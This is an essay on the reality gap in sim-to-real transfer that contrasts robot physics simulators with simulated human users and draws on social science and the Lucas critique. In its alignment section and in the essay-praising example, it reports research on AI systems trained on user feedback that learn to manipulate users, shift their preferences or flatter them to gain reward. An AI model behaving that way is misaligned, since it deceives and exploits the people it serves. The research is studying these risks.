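# The reality gap for simulated humans and for simulated physics

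## How policies move from simulation to reality, and what a simulated user is

Sim-to-real transfer means training a machine in a computer simulation and then using it in the real world. Engineers adopted it for robots, which learn slowly and break often. Companies and researchers now train and test recommender systems and chatbots in a similar way, using programs that simulate a shopper, a patient or someone who wants help with an essay. Systems trained this way tend to do worse in reality than in simulation. Roboticists have worked on that problem for about thirty years, and their methods often solve it well enough. Far fewer people have asked whether those methods still work when the simulation is of a person.

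### States, actions and the reality gap

A simulator consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of transition probabilities, written P(s′|s, a), the chance that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. For a robot that has to lift a box with a two-fingered gripper, the state includes the position of the fingers and the height and speed of the box, an action sets how hard to squeeze and how fast to rise, and the transition probabilities encode the physics. A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. The usual way to get a policy is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for example, 1 for lifting the box and 0 for dropping it) and adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to more reward.

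Now suppose nobody knows how slippery the box is. It weighs 10 newtons, and two fingers that each press with force N can hold up to 2μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. If an engineer sets μ to 0.5 in the simulator, 10 newtons from each finger is enough, and if the reward also discourages crushing the box, the policy will learn to press only slightly harder than that. If the real coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs to press with 12.5 newtons, so the policy that worked in simulation lets the real box slip.

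Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, define the resulting loss as

Gap(π) = V\*(real) − V(π, real)

where π is the policy, V(π, real) is the total reward it can expect in the real world, and V\*(real) is what the best possible policy would get there. If the best policy lifts 95 boxes in 100 and the simulator-trained one lifts 60, the gap is 0.35. The policy's success rate in the simulator does not enter into it.

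Usage of "reality gap" varies. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), uses the term only for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and uses "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's scores in the two. But a policy that drops every box in both environments is useless even though it has no performance gap. In practice, what matters is how much worse a policy performs in reality than the best real policy.

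Training also makes a simulator's errors more harmful than they look, because it optimizes for reward, including any reward that comes from the errors. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) warn that a learner can exploit features of the simulator that the real world lacks. They also single out friction as hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, so the trained policy's motor commands are too weak to get the robot moving.

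### The roboticists' tools

System identification means estimating a simulator's unknown parameters from measurements of the real system. For the box, an engineer would pull it through the gripper, record the force at which it slips and enter the resulting friction coefficient. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested how much a few measurements help. They used one simulator in place of reality, hid the mass and length of its pendulum, and fitted a second simulator to noisy recordings of it. Ten recordings raised the trained policy's score from −771 to −344 (higher is better), and forty more added almost nothing. The test was easy because only two parameters were unknown and the second simulator could match the first exactly once it had the right values. Real machines have backlash and delays that no choice of mass and length will reproduce.

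Domain randomization trains the policy across many versions of the simulator with varied parameters, so that the real system resembles one of them. The engineer draws a new friction coefficient at the start of every attempt, perhaps anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the policy that does best on average squeezes hard enough for most of the range. This permits zero-shot transfer, which means using the policy in the real world without further training there. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap can then stay small under certain conditions, the first of which is that the real system lies within the simulated range or close to it. But randomizing over a broad range can weaken the policy. When Rizvi and Tomar trained a single policy on every plausible pendulum, including the true one, it scored −749 on the true one, hardly better than with no information.

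A policy with a memory can avoid the compromise because it can learn about the friction from its first squeeze. In online adaptation, a policy uses its recent observations to infer which system it faces and adjusts to it. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, did this with two networks. The first estimates hidden properties such as mass and friction from a set of recent transitions (state, action, next state), and the second chooses the action from the current state and that estimate. The true values are available in simulation, so the first network can be trained to predict them. The adaptive policies beat plain domain randomization on a real arm pushing a box and in a simulated control task, although the best way to train the first network differed between tasks.

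Fine-tuning continues the training on the real system after transfer. It requires the real attempts that the simulator was supposed to save, so engineers try to keep it short. Iannotta and colleagues mention a marble-maze robot for which randomized training in simulation reduced the number of real steps needed afterwards. Aljalbout and colleagues end their general recipe with a related loop, in which engineers try the policy on the real machine, use the results to correct the simulator, and train again.

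The last tool is a penalty that lowers the reward wherever the designer has reason to distrust the simulator, for instance for squeezes far stronger than any in the recorded trials. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that compares simulated steps with a limited stock of real ones and lowers the reward for those that disagree. They add that penalising large or jerky actions has become common practice. The drawback is that the policy also gives up any good behaviour in the penalised regions.

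### A robot hand trained in simulation

The standard success story is *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), an OpenAI project that trained a policy to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. Each time the block reached the target orientation, the hand got a new target, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached fifty successes.

The team first calibrated the simulator against the real hand and then randomized around the calibrated values. In every episode they scaled surface friction by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and masses by between 0.5 and 1.5, and varied the block's size by up to 5%. To account for effects they could not model, they added delays, noise and small random pushes. They did not give the policy the hand's touch sensor readings, because they could not simulate them credibly. Randomization increased the simulated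 experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100.

On the real hand, the policy trained with randomization and memory managed a median of 13 consecutive rotations, though there were only ten trials and they ranged from 1 rotation to 50. Without randomization the median was 0, and with randomization but no memory it was 3 to 3.5. The policy evidently used its memory for something like identifying the block's properties, since after five seconds of simulated handling the memory's contents predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. In simulation the same policy reached the cap of 50 rotations, so much of the gap remained. The team also tried a sphere and got no more than a few rotations in a row, which they thought might be because they had not randomized any of the parameters for rolling.

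Later work improved on each part. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues widened the randomization ranges automatically and solved the cube with a policy trained only in simulation. *DeXtreme* (2022) reports a best run of 112 rotations on a cheaper, four-fingered hand. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a pick-and-place robot succeeds 96.8% of the time in simulation and 92.3% in reality, compared with 93.2% and 71.5% under ordinary domain randomization. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulator-trained policies have beaten human champions at drone racing, but that soft materials and contact between surfaces still cause problems.

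Those successes relied on a physical system whose properties engineers could measure, or vary in simulation if they could not measure them. The hand wore out and broke during the experiments, and repairs altered it, but the block's friction did not depend on the policy's goal.

The survey also lists people as a source of the gap. Robot simulators usually represent a person as a simple agent with preset movements and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit anything the designer got wrong.

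### Four kinds of simulated user

A user simulator is a program that stands in for a person by producing responses to a system's actions. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms above to conversation. The observable state is everything written so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and what comes next depends on how the user reacts. The user is therefore the transition function, P(s′|s, a), which here describes a person's behavior instead of the physics of a box. The same is true for a shop or a news feed, however the programmer builds the simulated person.

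The oldest way to make a simulated user is to write its rules by hand. *MUSE* (2026) describes a well-known example from 2007, which keeps the user's goals in a stack and works through them by fixed rules. Models of this kind can also include preference dynamics, the way a person's preferences change over time, including in response to a system's actions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item of content as another list x_t. The item's value to the user is their dot product, u_tᵀx_t. After each choice, the user's internal state changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and on the items the system displayed. For instance, a rule might shift the user's taste slightly towards football after every football video. The researcher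 knows the true dynamics, which is convenient for checking a method, but the simulated user contains only what the researcher put there.

Simulated users can also be models fitted to logs of real behaviour instead of hand-written rules. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used this approach for the search engine of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. From about 400 million records, they trained one network to generate customers with their requests and another to determine whether a customer buys, turns the page or leaves. A third network was trained to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, and its output served as the training signal. They then trained a search policy on the simulated customers and tested it on the live site, where it raised revenue by more than 2% over conventional methods. Because a strong learning algorithm could do well on the virtual customers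 and badly on the real ones, they penalized actions larger than most of those in the logs, a type of constraint also used in robotics. The policy sold more on the live site with this penalty than without it.

Carroll and colleagues also learn from logs, but they try to estimate the preferences behind the clicks. Their network predicted how preferences would shift under new recommenders almost as well as the true dynamics would have, but this result is only for simulated users. They note that the network has to extrapolate to histories the old recommender never produced, and they hope that logs from many different policies will help.

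A role-playing simulator is a general language model instructed to act as a user. The instruction gives it a goal, such as getting a text shortened, and sometimes a persona, such as an impatient person. This kind of simulator requires no data from people, which largely explains why it is the most common. Suh and colleagues describe its messages as overly cooperative, well structured and so predictable that the transition function is nearly deterministic. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants make worse simulated users. Presumably, the training that makes a model thorough and polite also makes it less likely to write incomplete requests as people do.

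A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. Naous and colleagues trained theirs to produce the user's side of recorded conversations. When it took over the role of the user, the score of GPT-4o, a strong assistant at the time, fell from 74.6% to 57.4% on coding and mathematics. Naous and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign of realism, but the simulator could also have lowered the score by leaving out requirements, which would hurt any assistant's performance. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier simulator could end a conversation before stating all its requirements.

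Gul and colleagues therefore rewarded a fine-tuned simulator for both conveying the whole task and fooling a detector that they kept retraining to recognize the simulator. In their October 2026 results, 46.2% of its conversations count as valid, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. The most natural of the role-playing models they tried passed as human in 10.2% of conversations. The standard is fairly lenient, since fooling one detector out of three is enough, yet more than half of the new simulator's conversations still fail the combined test.

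### Why alignment researchers simulate people

Most people who build user simulators want to improve an assistant or a shop. Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems pursue what people intend, use them because a system that learns from human feedback can get more reward by changing the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender might get more clicks by moving its users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. A robot handling a cardboard box has no comparable way to increase its reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces the incentive to reinforcement learning itself, which favours any influence over the source of the reward, and lists emotions, beliefs and preferences among the things a chatbot could influence.

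Finding out whether a system really learns this requires training one and observing what it does. Doing so on real people would be slow and expensive. Shi and colleagues note that even ordinary trial and error takes money and days to months of waiting, and annoys customers. It could also do harm. Williams and colleagues use some 128,000 opening prompts, in some of which a user tells a chatbot therapist that they feel drawn to drugs or violence, and the chatbot learns by trying replies and keeping those that please. No ethics board would allow that with patients. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does report experiments on real people, with participants in the United States, Britain and India and conversations about public policy, finance and health. But that design suits a finished model better than one that is still learning and has to try the harmful reply many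 times.

The simulated users are language models. Williams and colleagues used a small one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to supply the feedback in most of their scenarios, but switched to a different model in one scenario because the small one was not realistic enough. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) train language models to compete for simulated audiences, and they borrow the term "sim-to-real" from robotics for the hope that such results carry over to reality. Williams and colleagues are more guarded, conceding that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting and basing their case on its being plausible for some small minority of users.

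Roboticists have a list of methods to try before they trust a result from simulation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes the gap between simulated and real human behaviour as largely unexamined. Which of the roboticists' methods also work for simulated people, which work only with new data from real people, and which fail in principle?

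## The view that people differ in kind from physical systems

One answer is that most of these methods fail, because a person is a different kind of thing from a box or a pendulum. Social scientists developed this view in the twentieth century while debating whether they could copy the methods of physics, so its best statements don't discuss robots or chatbots. It combines four claims: people differ in how they respond to something, not only in how strongly; regularities in their behaviour belong to a time and a culture; people react to being predicted or steered; and measuring a person can change that person. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and some describe practical difficulties that their proponents mistook for impossibilities.

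### The same action with a different meaning

The same formula applies to every box in the gripper. Boxes differ in their friction coefficient. An engineer who does not know the coefficient at least knows that it is a number and roughly how large it can be.

In *Social Psychology as Social Construction*, the social psychologist Kenneth Gergen recalls one of his early experiments, in which a graduate student interviewed undergraduates, asked them to rate themselves, and subtly agreed whenever they rated themselves well. Their ratings rose during the interview and were still higher in a private test afterwards. Gergen treated another group in the same way but told them that the interviewer would be practising interview techniques, and for them the agreement had little effect. He had staged the agreement in both groups, so the difference came from how the students interpreted it. The sociologist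 Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, treats it as basic to social science that people respond to the meaning a situation has for them, at times more than to its objective features.

Berg (1979), in *Crisis or Quandary in Social Psychology*, finds the same difficulty in the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs clash. "Smoking causes cancer" and "I smoke" clash only for someone who also thinks that people ought to look after their health, which is a premise the psychologist has added. A smoker who regards the risk as nobody else's business may feel no discomfort.

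The fact that people's responses depend on interpretation does not by itself show that they differ in kind from physical systems. Physical systems also respond differently in different conditions (wet cardboard crumples where dry cardboard slips), and engineers add the condition to the model. A psychologist can add the interpretation too, as Gergen did when he varied what he told the students. The argument also needs his further premise that there is virtually no limit to the ways people can interpret an event, because then nobody could specify the range of interpretations to randomize over. That may well be true over centuries, but the students at one university in one year evidently agreed enough about what an interviewer's approval meant for the experiment to produce a result.

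### Findings that expire

Gergen came to doubt that such a result would last. Melancholy was a common idea in the sixteenth century, as nervous breakdown was in the early twentieth, and both have since faded. *Social Psychology As History* (Gergen, 1973) extended the doubt to social psychology in general. Social psychologists explain behaviour mostly by dispositions that people acquire, which change with the culture. For example, the variables that predicted protest against the Vietnam War early in the war differed sharply from those that predicted it later. Gergen concluded that the field's main principles were "firmly wedded to historical circumstances", which would make social psychology a kind of history.

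The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach reached a similar conclusion in 1975. He had looked for rules about which teaching methods suit which pupils, and found that each rule depended on further circumstances, which in turn depended on others. He wrote that "generalizations decay", meaning that a finding that describes the present well will explain less over time, until it is of interest only to historians.

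For someone building a simulator, Cronbach's point matters mainly because of how fast regularities in behavior decay. One that takes fifty years to decay is good enough for testing a chatbot that its makers will replace within the year. Habits of talking to chatbots probably change faster. A fine-tuned simulator learns from people who used the assistants of a particular period, and once people discover that an assistant can handle careless half-sentences, they have less reason to write whole ones.

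### Schlenker's reply

The social psychologist Barry Schlenker answered Gergen in 1974. According to Berg, Schlenker thought that Gergen had chosen his examples at the wrong level of abstraction. A finding about who protests against a particular war is too specific to be expected to last. Schlenker held that more general theories, such as the theory that people judge themselves by comparison with others, describe regularities that do persist through history. He also proposed that theories take an if/then form, with historical circumstances among the conditions. Physicists routinely state conditions in this way. Water boils at 100°C if the pressure is one atmosphere, and this condition doesn't make boiling a historical phenomenon.

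Gergen replied that regularities as general as Schlenker's predict very little. Someone who knows that people compare themselves with others still cannot predict whom they will pick or what they will do about it. Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, also objects to the if/then form, because a theory becomes untestable if its defenders can keep qualifying it. Berg illustrates this with an invented case. Researchers find in 1965 that educated people are less authoritarian, but in 1985 they find no difference. Perhaps people with little schooling had heard about the first finding, disliked the implied criticism and changed their answers. The theorist therefore amends the theory to say that education reduces authoritarianism under the conditions of 1965 but not under those of 1985. But the first finding may have been a mistake, and the amended theory provides no way to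 check.

Schlenker's reply works when a psychologist can name the "if" condition of a law in advance and measure it separately, as a physicist can measure the pressure before water boils. It doesn't work when the condition is only a date, such as "the conditions of 1985", because a theory limited in that way predicts nothing about 1995. The reply therefore answers the claim that general laws of behaviour are impossible, but it is little help to someone whose data all come from one period. Berg doubts that evidence could ever settle the wider dispute, since any regularity that has held so far might fail in some unforeseen circumstance, and any amount of variation might hide an order that nobody has found yet.

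Gergen thought a different objection was the most powerful, namely that the basic processes of motivation and cognition are fixed in human nature and only their expression changes. He eventually answered that psychologists can identify an inner process only through a theory they already hold, so the evidence for stable processes is partly their own construction. That answer seems too broad, since physicists also need a theory to infer a force from an instrument reading. But even if the objection is correct, it does not help a user simulator, which has to produce what people type and click. These are expressions of the basic processes, so they can change even if the processes do not.

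### Forecasts that change the outcome

Culture would drift even if nobody studied it, but people also react to the study itself. Merton thought this reaction had no parallel in nature, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. He imagined a solvent, well-run bank in 1932 that is falsely rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads to behaviour that makes it true. He added that such errors are hard to correct because the person who started the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof.

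Merton's main concern was race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers who were unemployed and excluded from the unions took jobs with employers facing strikes. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers. A statistician using records from the years of exclusion would have found a real correlation between race and strikebreaking, but would have been quite wrong to predict from it that Black workers would keep breaking strikes once the unions admitted them.

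*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) reports that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because they can defeat themselves. If the government forecasts a wheat shortage, for example, farmers may respond by planting more, and there may be no shortage. This is the strongest claim of principle among the arguments for this view, but it goes too far, because an economic forecaster can allow for the effect of publication, though an astronomer never has to. Perdomo proves that it is always possible to make forecasts that remain calibrated despite their own influence.

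A forecast can also change the outcome without the person concerned hearing of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The same can happen with machines, as when an engineer replaces a bearing because a model predicted that it would fail. Unlike a bearing, a patient can also respond to the prediction itself. Fybish and Susnjak imagine one who exaggerates their symptoms because they know that high-risk patients get extra care. Reflexivity is the general term for the dependence of people's behaviour on the policy, prediction or theory applied to them.

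### Classifying and measuring people

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower form of reflexivity. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he calls people "moving targets" because experts define a kind of person, the people classified this way change in response, and the definition no longer quite fits. Hacking called this the looping effect. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) lists the cases he studied, including multiple personality in the 1980s, autism and obesity. Tsou (2025), who examines the account critically, uses depression as an example. People with the diagnosis may act as the prevailing stereotype suggests, for instance by expressing their depression as guilt, and psychiatrists may then have to revise the category. Sulphur does not react to being classified, and although bacteria change in response to drugs, they do so without learning what anyone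 calls them.

It is hard to say how much of this matters to a simulator. A loop that passes through clinics and public opinion probably takes years. If a recommender system privately labels someone a football fan, that person cannot react to a label they never see, but they can react to the football content the system shows them because of it.

Hacking also says of people that "our investigations interact with them, and change them", which casts doubt on measurements of people. An engineer can pull a box through a gripper and leave its friction roughly unchanged, but in Gergen's experiment the interviewer's agreement raised the self-ratings that the interview was collecting. A control group without this feedback showed no such rise, so asking the questions was not enough to raise the ratings. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case how much a given measurement changes people.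 This is a practical difficulty until someone shows that every measurement changes people too much.

### The Lucas critique

The most exact version of the argument comes from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. They had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, θ is a list of parameters that economists estimate from past data, and ε is a random shock. This is a transition function like a robot simulator's, with the government in the place of the robot. To compare policies, economists estimated θ, put in a different x and calculated the result. The method works only if θ stays the same whatever the government does.

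Suppose households spend what they expect to be able to keep spending. For years, half of all $100 rises in monthly income have been permanent and half have lasted only a month, and households cannot tell at first which kind they have received. A household that gets a rise expects to keep about $50 of it on average, so it spends $50 more. An economist who studies ten thousand such households finds that spending rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar of income. The estimate is accurate, and it will keep giving good forecasts as long as incomes follow the same pattern.

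Now the government announces a permanent payment of $100 a month. The model predicts that each household will spend another $50, but households know that the payment will continue, so they spend the full $100. If the government instead announces a single payment of $100, the model again predicts $50, but households save nearly all of it to spread over the years ahead. Households follow the same rule in both cases, which is to spend what they can sustain. The 0.5 came from that rule combined with the mix of income rises they were used to, so it doesn't hold for either payment. It was never a property of households in the way that friction is a property of cardboard.

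Lucas applied the same reasoning to a tax credit for investment. The standard estimate of its effect assumed that firms expected every change in the credit to be permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end have a reason to invest before it does. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasts one year and is then unavailable for five would have about 4.5 times the effect in the standard estimate. He put the effect at about 7 times the standard estimate if firms always expected the credit to lapse at once. He thought a more realistic model would reduce the 4.5 figure somewhat.

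In Lucas's third case, inflation, a seller whose price rises cannot tell at once whether customers want more of her goods or all prices are going up, and only the first is a reason to produce more. She therefore attributes a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any unexpected price change to demand for her goods, where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half. If the government makes the general level more erratic, so that σ² is three times τ², the fraction falls to a quarter. Using surprise inflation to raise output therefore makes sellers respond less to price changes.

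Lucas concludes that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". He holds that this is true in principle of models of that type, and that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. But he thinks comparison may still be possible if the government follows a fixed rule that people understand. The parameters θ then become a function of that rule, and economists may be able to estimate the function from past data. In effect, they would be looking for deeper parameters that stay the same when policy changes.

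His evidence comes from worked models in which people know the policy and respond to it optimally. Real people may not notice a new policy for some time, and the old estimate may keep working until they do. Keynesian economists doubted that shifts of this kind explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. So the critique shows that a fitted relation can break when the policy changes. How badly it breaks depends on how much people's expectations contributed to it, and the logs do not record that.

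### A simulator fitted to one system's logs

Suppose a company's writing assistant praises one essay in five, mostly the good ones, and in its logs the users who get praise come back more often. A simulator fitted to those logs will reproduce that relation. A policy trained in the simulator to maximize return visits will praise every essay, and real users will sooner or later notice that it does. The praise will then carry no information about their writing, and they will have as much reason to discount it as Lucas's seller has to discount a general rise in prices.

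More logs from the same assistant would not have prevented this, since even a billion conversations under the old policy would contain only the old relation. The usual check, testing the simulator on conversations kept out of its training, would not have prevented it either, because those conversations also come from the old policy. The penalty for unfamiliar actions that Shi and colleagues used at Taobao could also fail, because each compliment is of a kind that occurs in the logs and only the rule for giving them is new.

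The simulator's transition function has changed from P(s′|s, a) to P(s′|s, a, π), where π is the assistant's policy. Chen and colleagues define the reality gap by scoring every policy on the same real system, but here each policy creates its own system. Adding everything the user believes about the assistant to the state restores a single transition function. This is correct, and it means the apparent impossibility is a shortage of data, because logs from one policy contain only users with the beliefs that go with that policy. Logs from several policies, or an experiment that deliberately changes the rule, would show how users with other beliefs behave.

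Small policy changes may do no harm. The Taobao search policy worked on the live site, presumably because it gave shoppers little reason to revise their idea of what a search engine does.

The prospects are worse for research on manipulation. Lucas saw no way to forecast how consumers would respond to policies that deliberately fool them, and he concluded that policy makers must take people into their confidence if they want to predict their responses. A manipulative chatbot can hardly do that, since much of its influence depends on users not knowing the rule it follows.

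## The view that simulated people are a harder case of the same problem

People who hold the opposing view accept most of these observations but deny that they make simulated people a special case. Beliefs and habits are hard to measure, but so are many things inside a machine. Aljalbout and colleagues more or less assume this view when they list human behaviour alongside batteries and worn joints. The first argument for it is that physics simulators are themselves inaccurate.

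### Physics simulators are wrong too

When a gripper closes on a box, the cardboard deforms slightly, friction varies with the speed of sliding, and the surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators replace this with point contacts and simplified friction to save computing time, which can produce forces that don't exist and grasps that come loose for no physical reason. The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists many more errors. Simulators usually treat robot limbs as rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate under load. They model motors as delivering the commanded torque instantly, and rarely include the delays and lost messages of a real communication link. Turbulence is chaotic, so even a perfect model could not reproduce a particular gust.

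Machines also change over time, as gears wear and motors heat up. The battery is perhaps the closest parallel to a person. Its voltage depends on the load and on the temperature and age of its cells, so the same command can produce less torque late in a run than early on. A policy that accelerates hard therefore leaves the robot weaker than a gentle policy does, an effect that simulators rarely model.

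Transfer still works, as the drones and the robot hand showed. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a simulator cannot copy the real dynamics exactly in practice and does not need to, because a policy can be robust to the differences. If the simulator's equations are wrong, and not only its parameters, engineers can train a network on the differences between simulated and recorded movements and use it to correct the simulator. Researchers have built these learned residual models for fast drone flight and a soft arm driven by air pressure. Fine-tuning a user simulator on records of real users corrects it in a roughly similar way.

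This is a good answer to anyone who demands a faithful copy of a person before trusting any simulation, but it does not show that errors about people are as tolerable as errors about machines. A simulator with the wrong friction still gets gravity and the conservation of momentum right, and these rule out most of what the box might do next. Nothing comparable limits what a user might type. The battery also responds only to the current the motors draw, whatever the reason, whereas Gergen's students responded to what they thought the interviewer was doing.

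### Putting the person's beliefs into the state

The answer to that is to make what the students thought part of the state. If the state includes a person's beliefs, trust, preferences and expectations about the system, the transition rule no longer has to depend on the policy.

The assistant that praises essays shows how this works. Suppose that one essay in five is good and that the assistant used to praise exactly those. A user remembers having submitted n essays, of which the assistant praised k. If the user assumes that good essays always get praise, then the chance that a praised essay is good is

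0.2 / (k/n)

When the assistant has praised 2 of 10 essays, this chance is 1, and the user takes praise at face value. The company then switches to a policy that praises everything. Ten essays later, the assistant has praised 12 of 20, and the chance has dropped to a third. Suppose the user's probability of returning depends on this chance. Each essay raises n by one, and raises k by one if the assistant praised it. These rules are the same under both policies, because the policy affects the user only through the replies the user has seen. If the user reads about the new policy in a newspaper, the article is one more observation that changes the state.

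Roboticists already model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the state includes things the robot cannot sense and the policy acts on its best guess about them. Suh and colleagues apply the same mathematics to conversation. The hidden part of the state is the user's intent, which affects what the user writes but which the assistant never observes.

So reflexivity requires no new mathematics, but the same argument applies to any sequence of events, because every sequence follows a fixed rule if the state includes the entire past. Each state then occurs only once, so nobody can learn the rule from data. The argument is useful only if a short list of hidden variables can replace the entire past and researchers can find out how those variables change.

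For people, both the hidden variables and the transition rule are in doubt. A real user may forget old essays, ask a friend for a second opinion, or trust the assistant completely until it gives one absurd compliment. Each possibility is a different transition rule, and the old logs fit all of them about equally well because the share of praised essays always stayed near one in five. An engineer can measure the battery's voltage directly, but Suh and colleagues had to obtain their users' intents by asking a language model to summarize what each person seemed to want. Intent is one of the easier hidden variables to infer, because people usually give some sign of it in what they write, while they have less reason to mention how much they trust the assistant.

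### The search for deep parameters

Economists had the same problem after the Lucas critique, and many responded by looking for deep parameters. These describe people's tastes and the available technology, such as how patient households are or how much a factory can make from given materials. They hope that a new policy changes people's beliefs and opportunities but not these parameters.

In the monthly payments example, the figure of 0.5 no longer held under a new policy, but the underlying rule that households spend what they can sustain still did. An economist who knows that rule needs only to find out how much of a new payment is permanent. Similarly, a researcher studying a chatbot would estimate how users come to trust an assistant, instead of how often they return to the current one.

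The obvious objection is that tastes change too. A household that has received a monthly payment for ten years may lose the habit of saving. Carroll and colleagues model this problem in recommender systems, where a user's preferences shift with the content they are shown. If the user's taste is the deep parameter, the policy is changing a parameter that was supposed to stay fixed.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave a well-known reply in 1977, arguing that what looks like a new taste is usually an old taste combined with new experience. People who listen to a lot of music enjoy it more as they learn to appreciate it, but on this account their underlying taste for music has not changed. This is the enlarged-state argument again, with experience as the added variable. It keeps the parameter fixed by moving it a level deeper, where it is even harder to observe. It is also open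 to Gergen's complaint about if/then theories, since an economist who can always assume another unseen experience is hard to prove wrong.

### Predicting the effects of experiments

A designer might not need deep parameters if a language model can predict what people will do. Researchers have tested this in many ways since 2024, and the results depend heavily on whether the model is predicting the average effect of a treatment, the opinions of a population or the answers of one person.

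The models do best at predicting average effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 effects. They showed GPT-4 the materials from each experimental condition and had it answer as members of such a sample. They took the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

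The predicted effects were also systematically too large, which a correlation does not reveal. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1.

Psychology experiments revealed a different weakness. The paper *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. They recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on some other factor. For example, it would be a main effect if praise brought users back, and an interaction if it brought back beginners but put off experts. Interactions matter more for training a policy, because a policy should act differently in different states.

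GPT-4 is an old model by now. The best recent evidence comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave language models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized trials, and asked them to predict the results. To make sure the models could not have read the answers, she used only studies whose findings became public after each model's training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Half of the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, or less than one point on an IQ scale.

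Most of the real effects were small, so a forecaster who knew nothing could also have come fairly close. Guessing the average effect from the other papers gives a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. Some of Astra's error comes from the trials, which measure effects imprecisely. Vivalt corrects for this in the studies that report their precision, where the errors are about 0.015 for Astra and 0.038 for always predicting zero.

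The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. That could help someone training a policy on simulated users, since the roboticists' penalty for untrustworthy regions requires a way to identify them.

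These results are evidence against the idea that people are too changeable to predict, at least over a few months. But they concern averages over many people, in trials that researchers had described in enough detail to forecast. The models predicted a number from a trial's plan and did not simulate anyone's side of a conversation.

### Predicting what particular people say

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

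The simulated people gave the same answer as the real ones 68.85% of the time. The real people took the survey again two weeks later and matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85%. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure, so the interview helped, but most of the accuracy was possible without it. In a later version, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated interview questions, and the 85% became 83%.

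The results were weaker in five economic games played for money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In these games, predictions from interviews were not significantly closer to people's choices than predictions from demographic facts alone.

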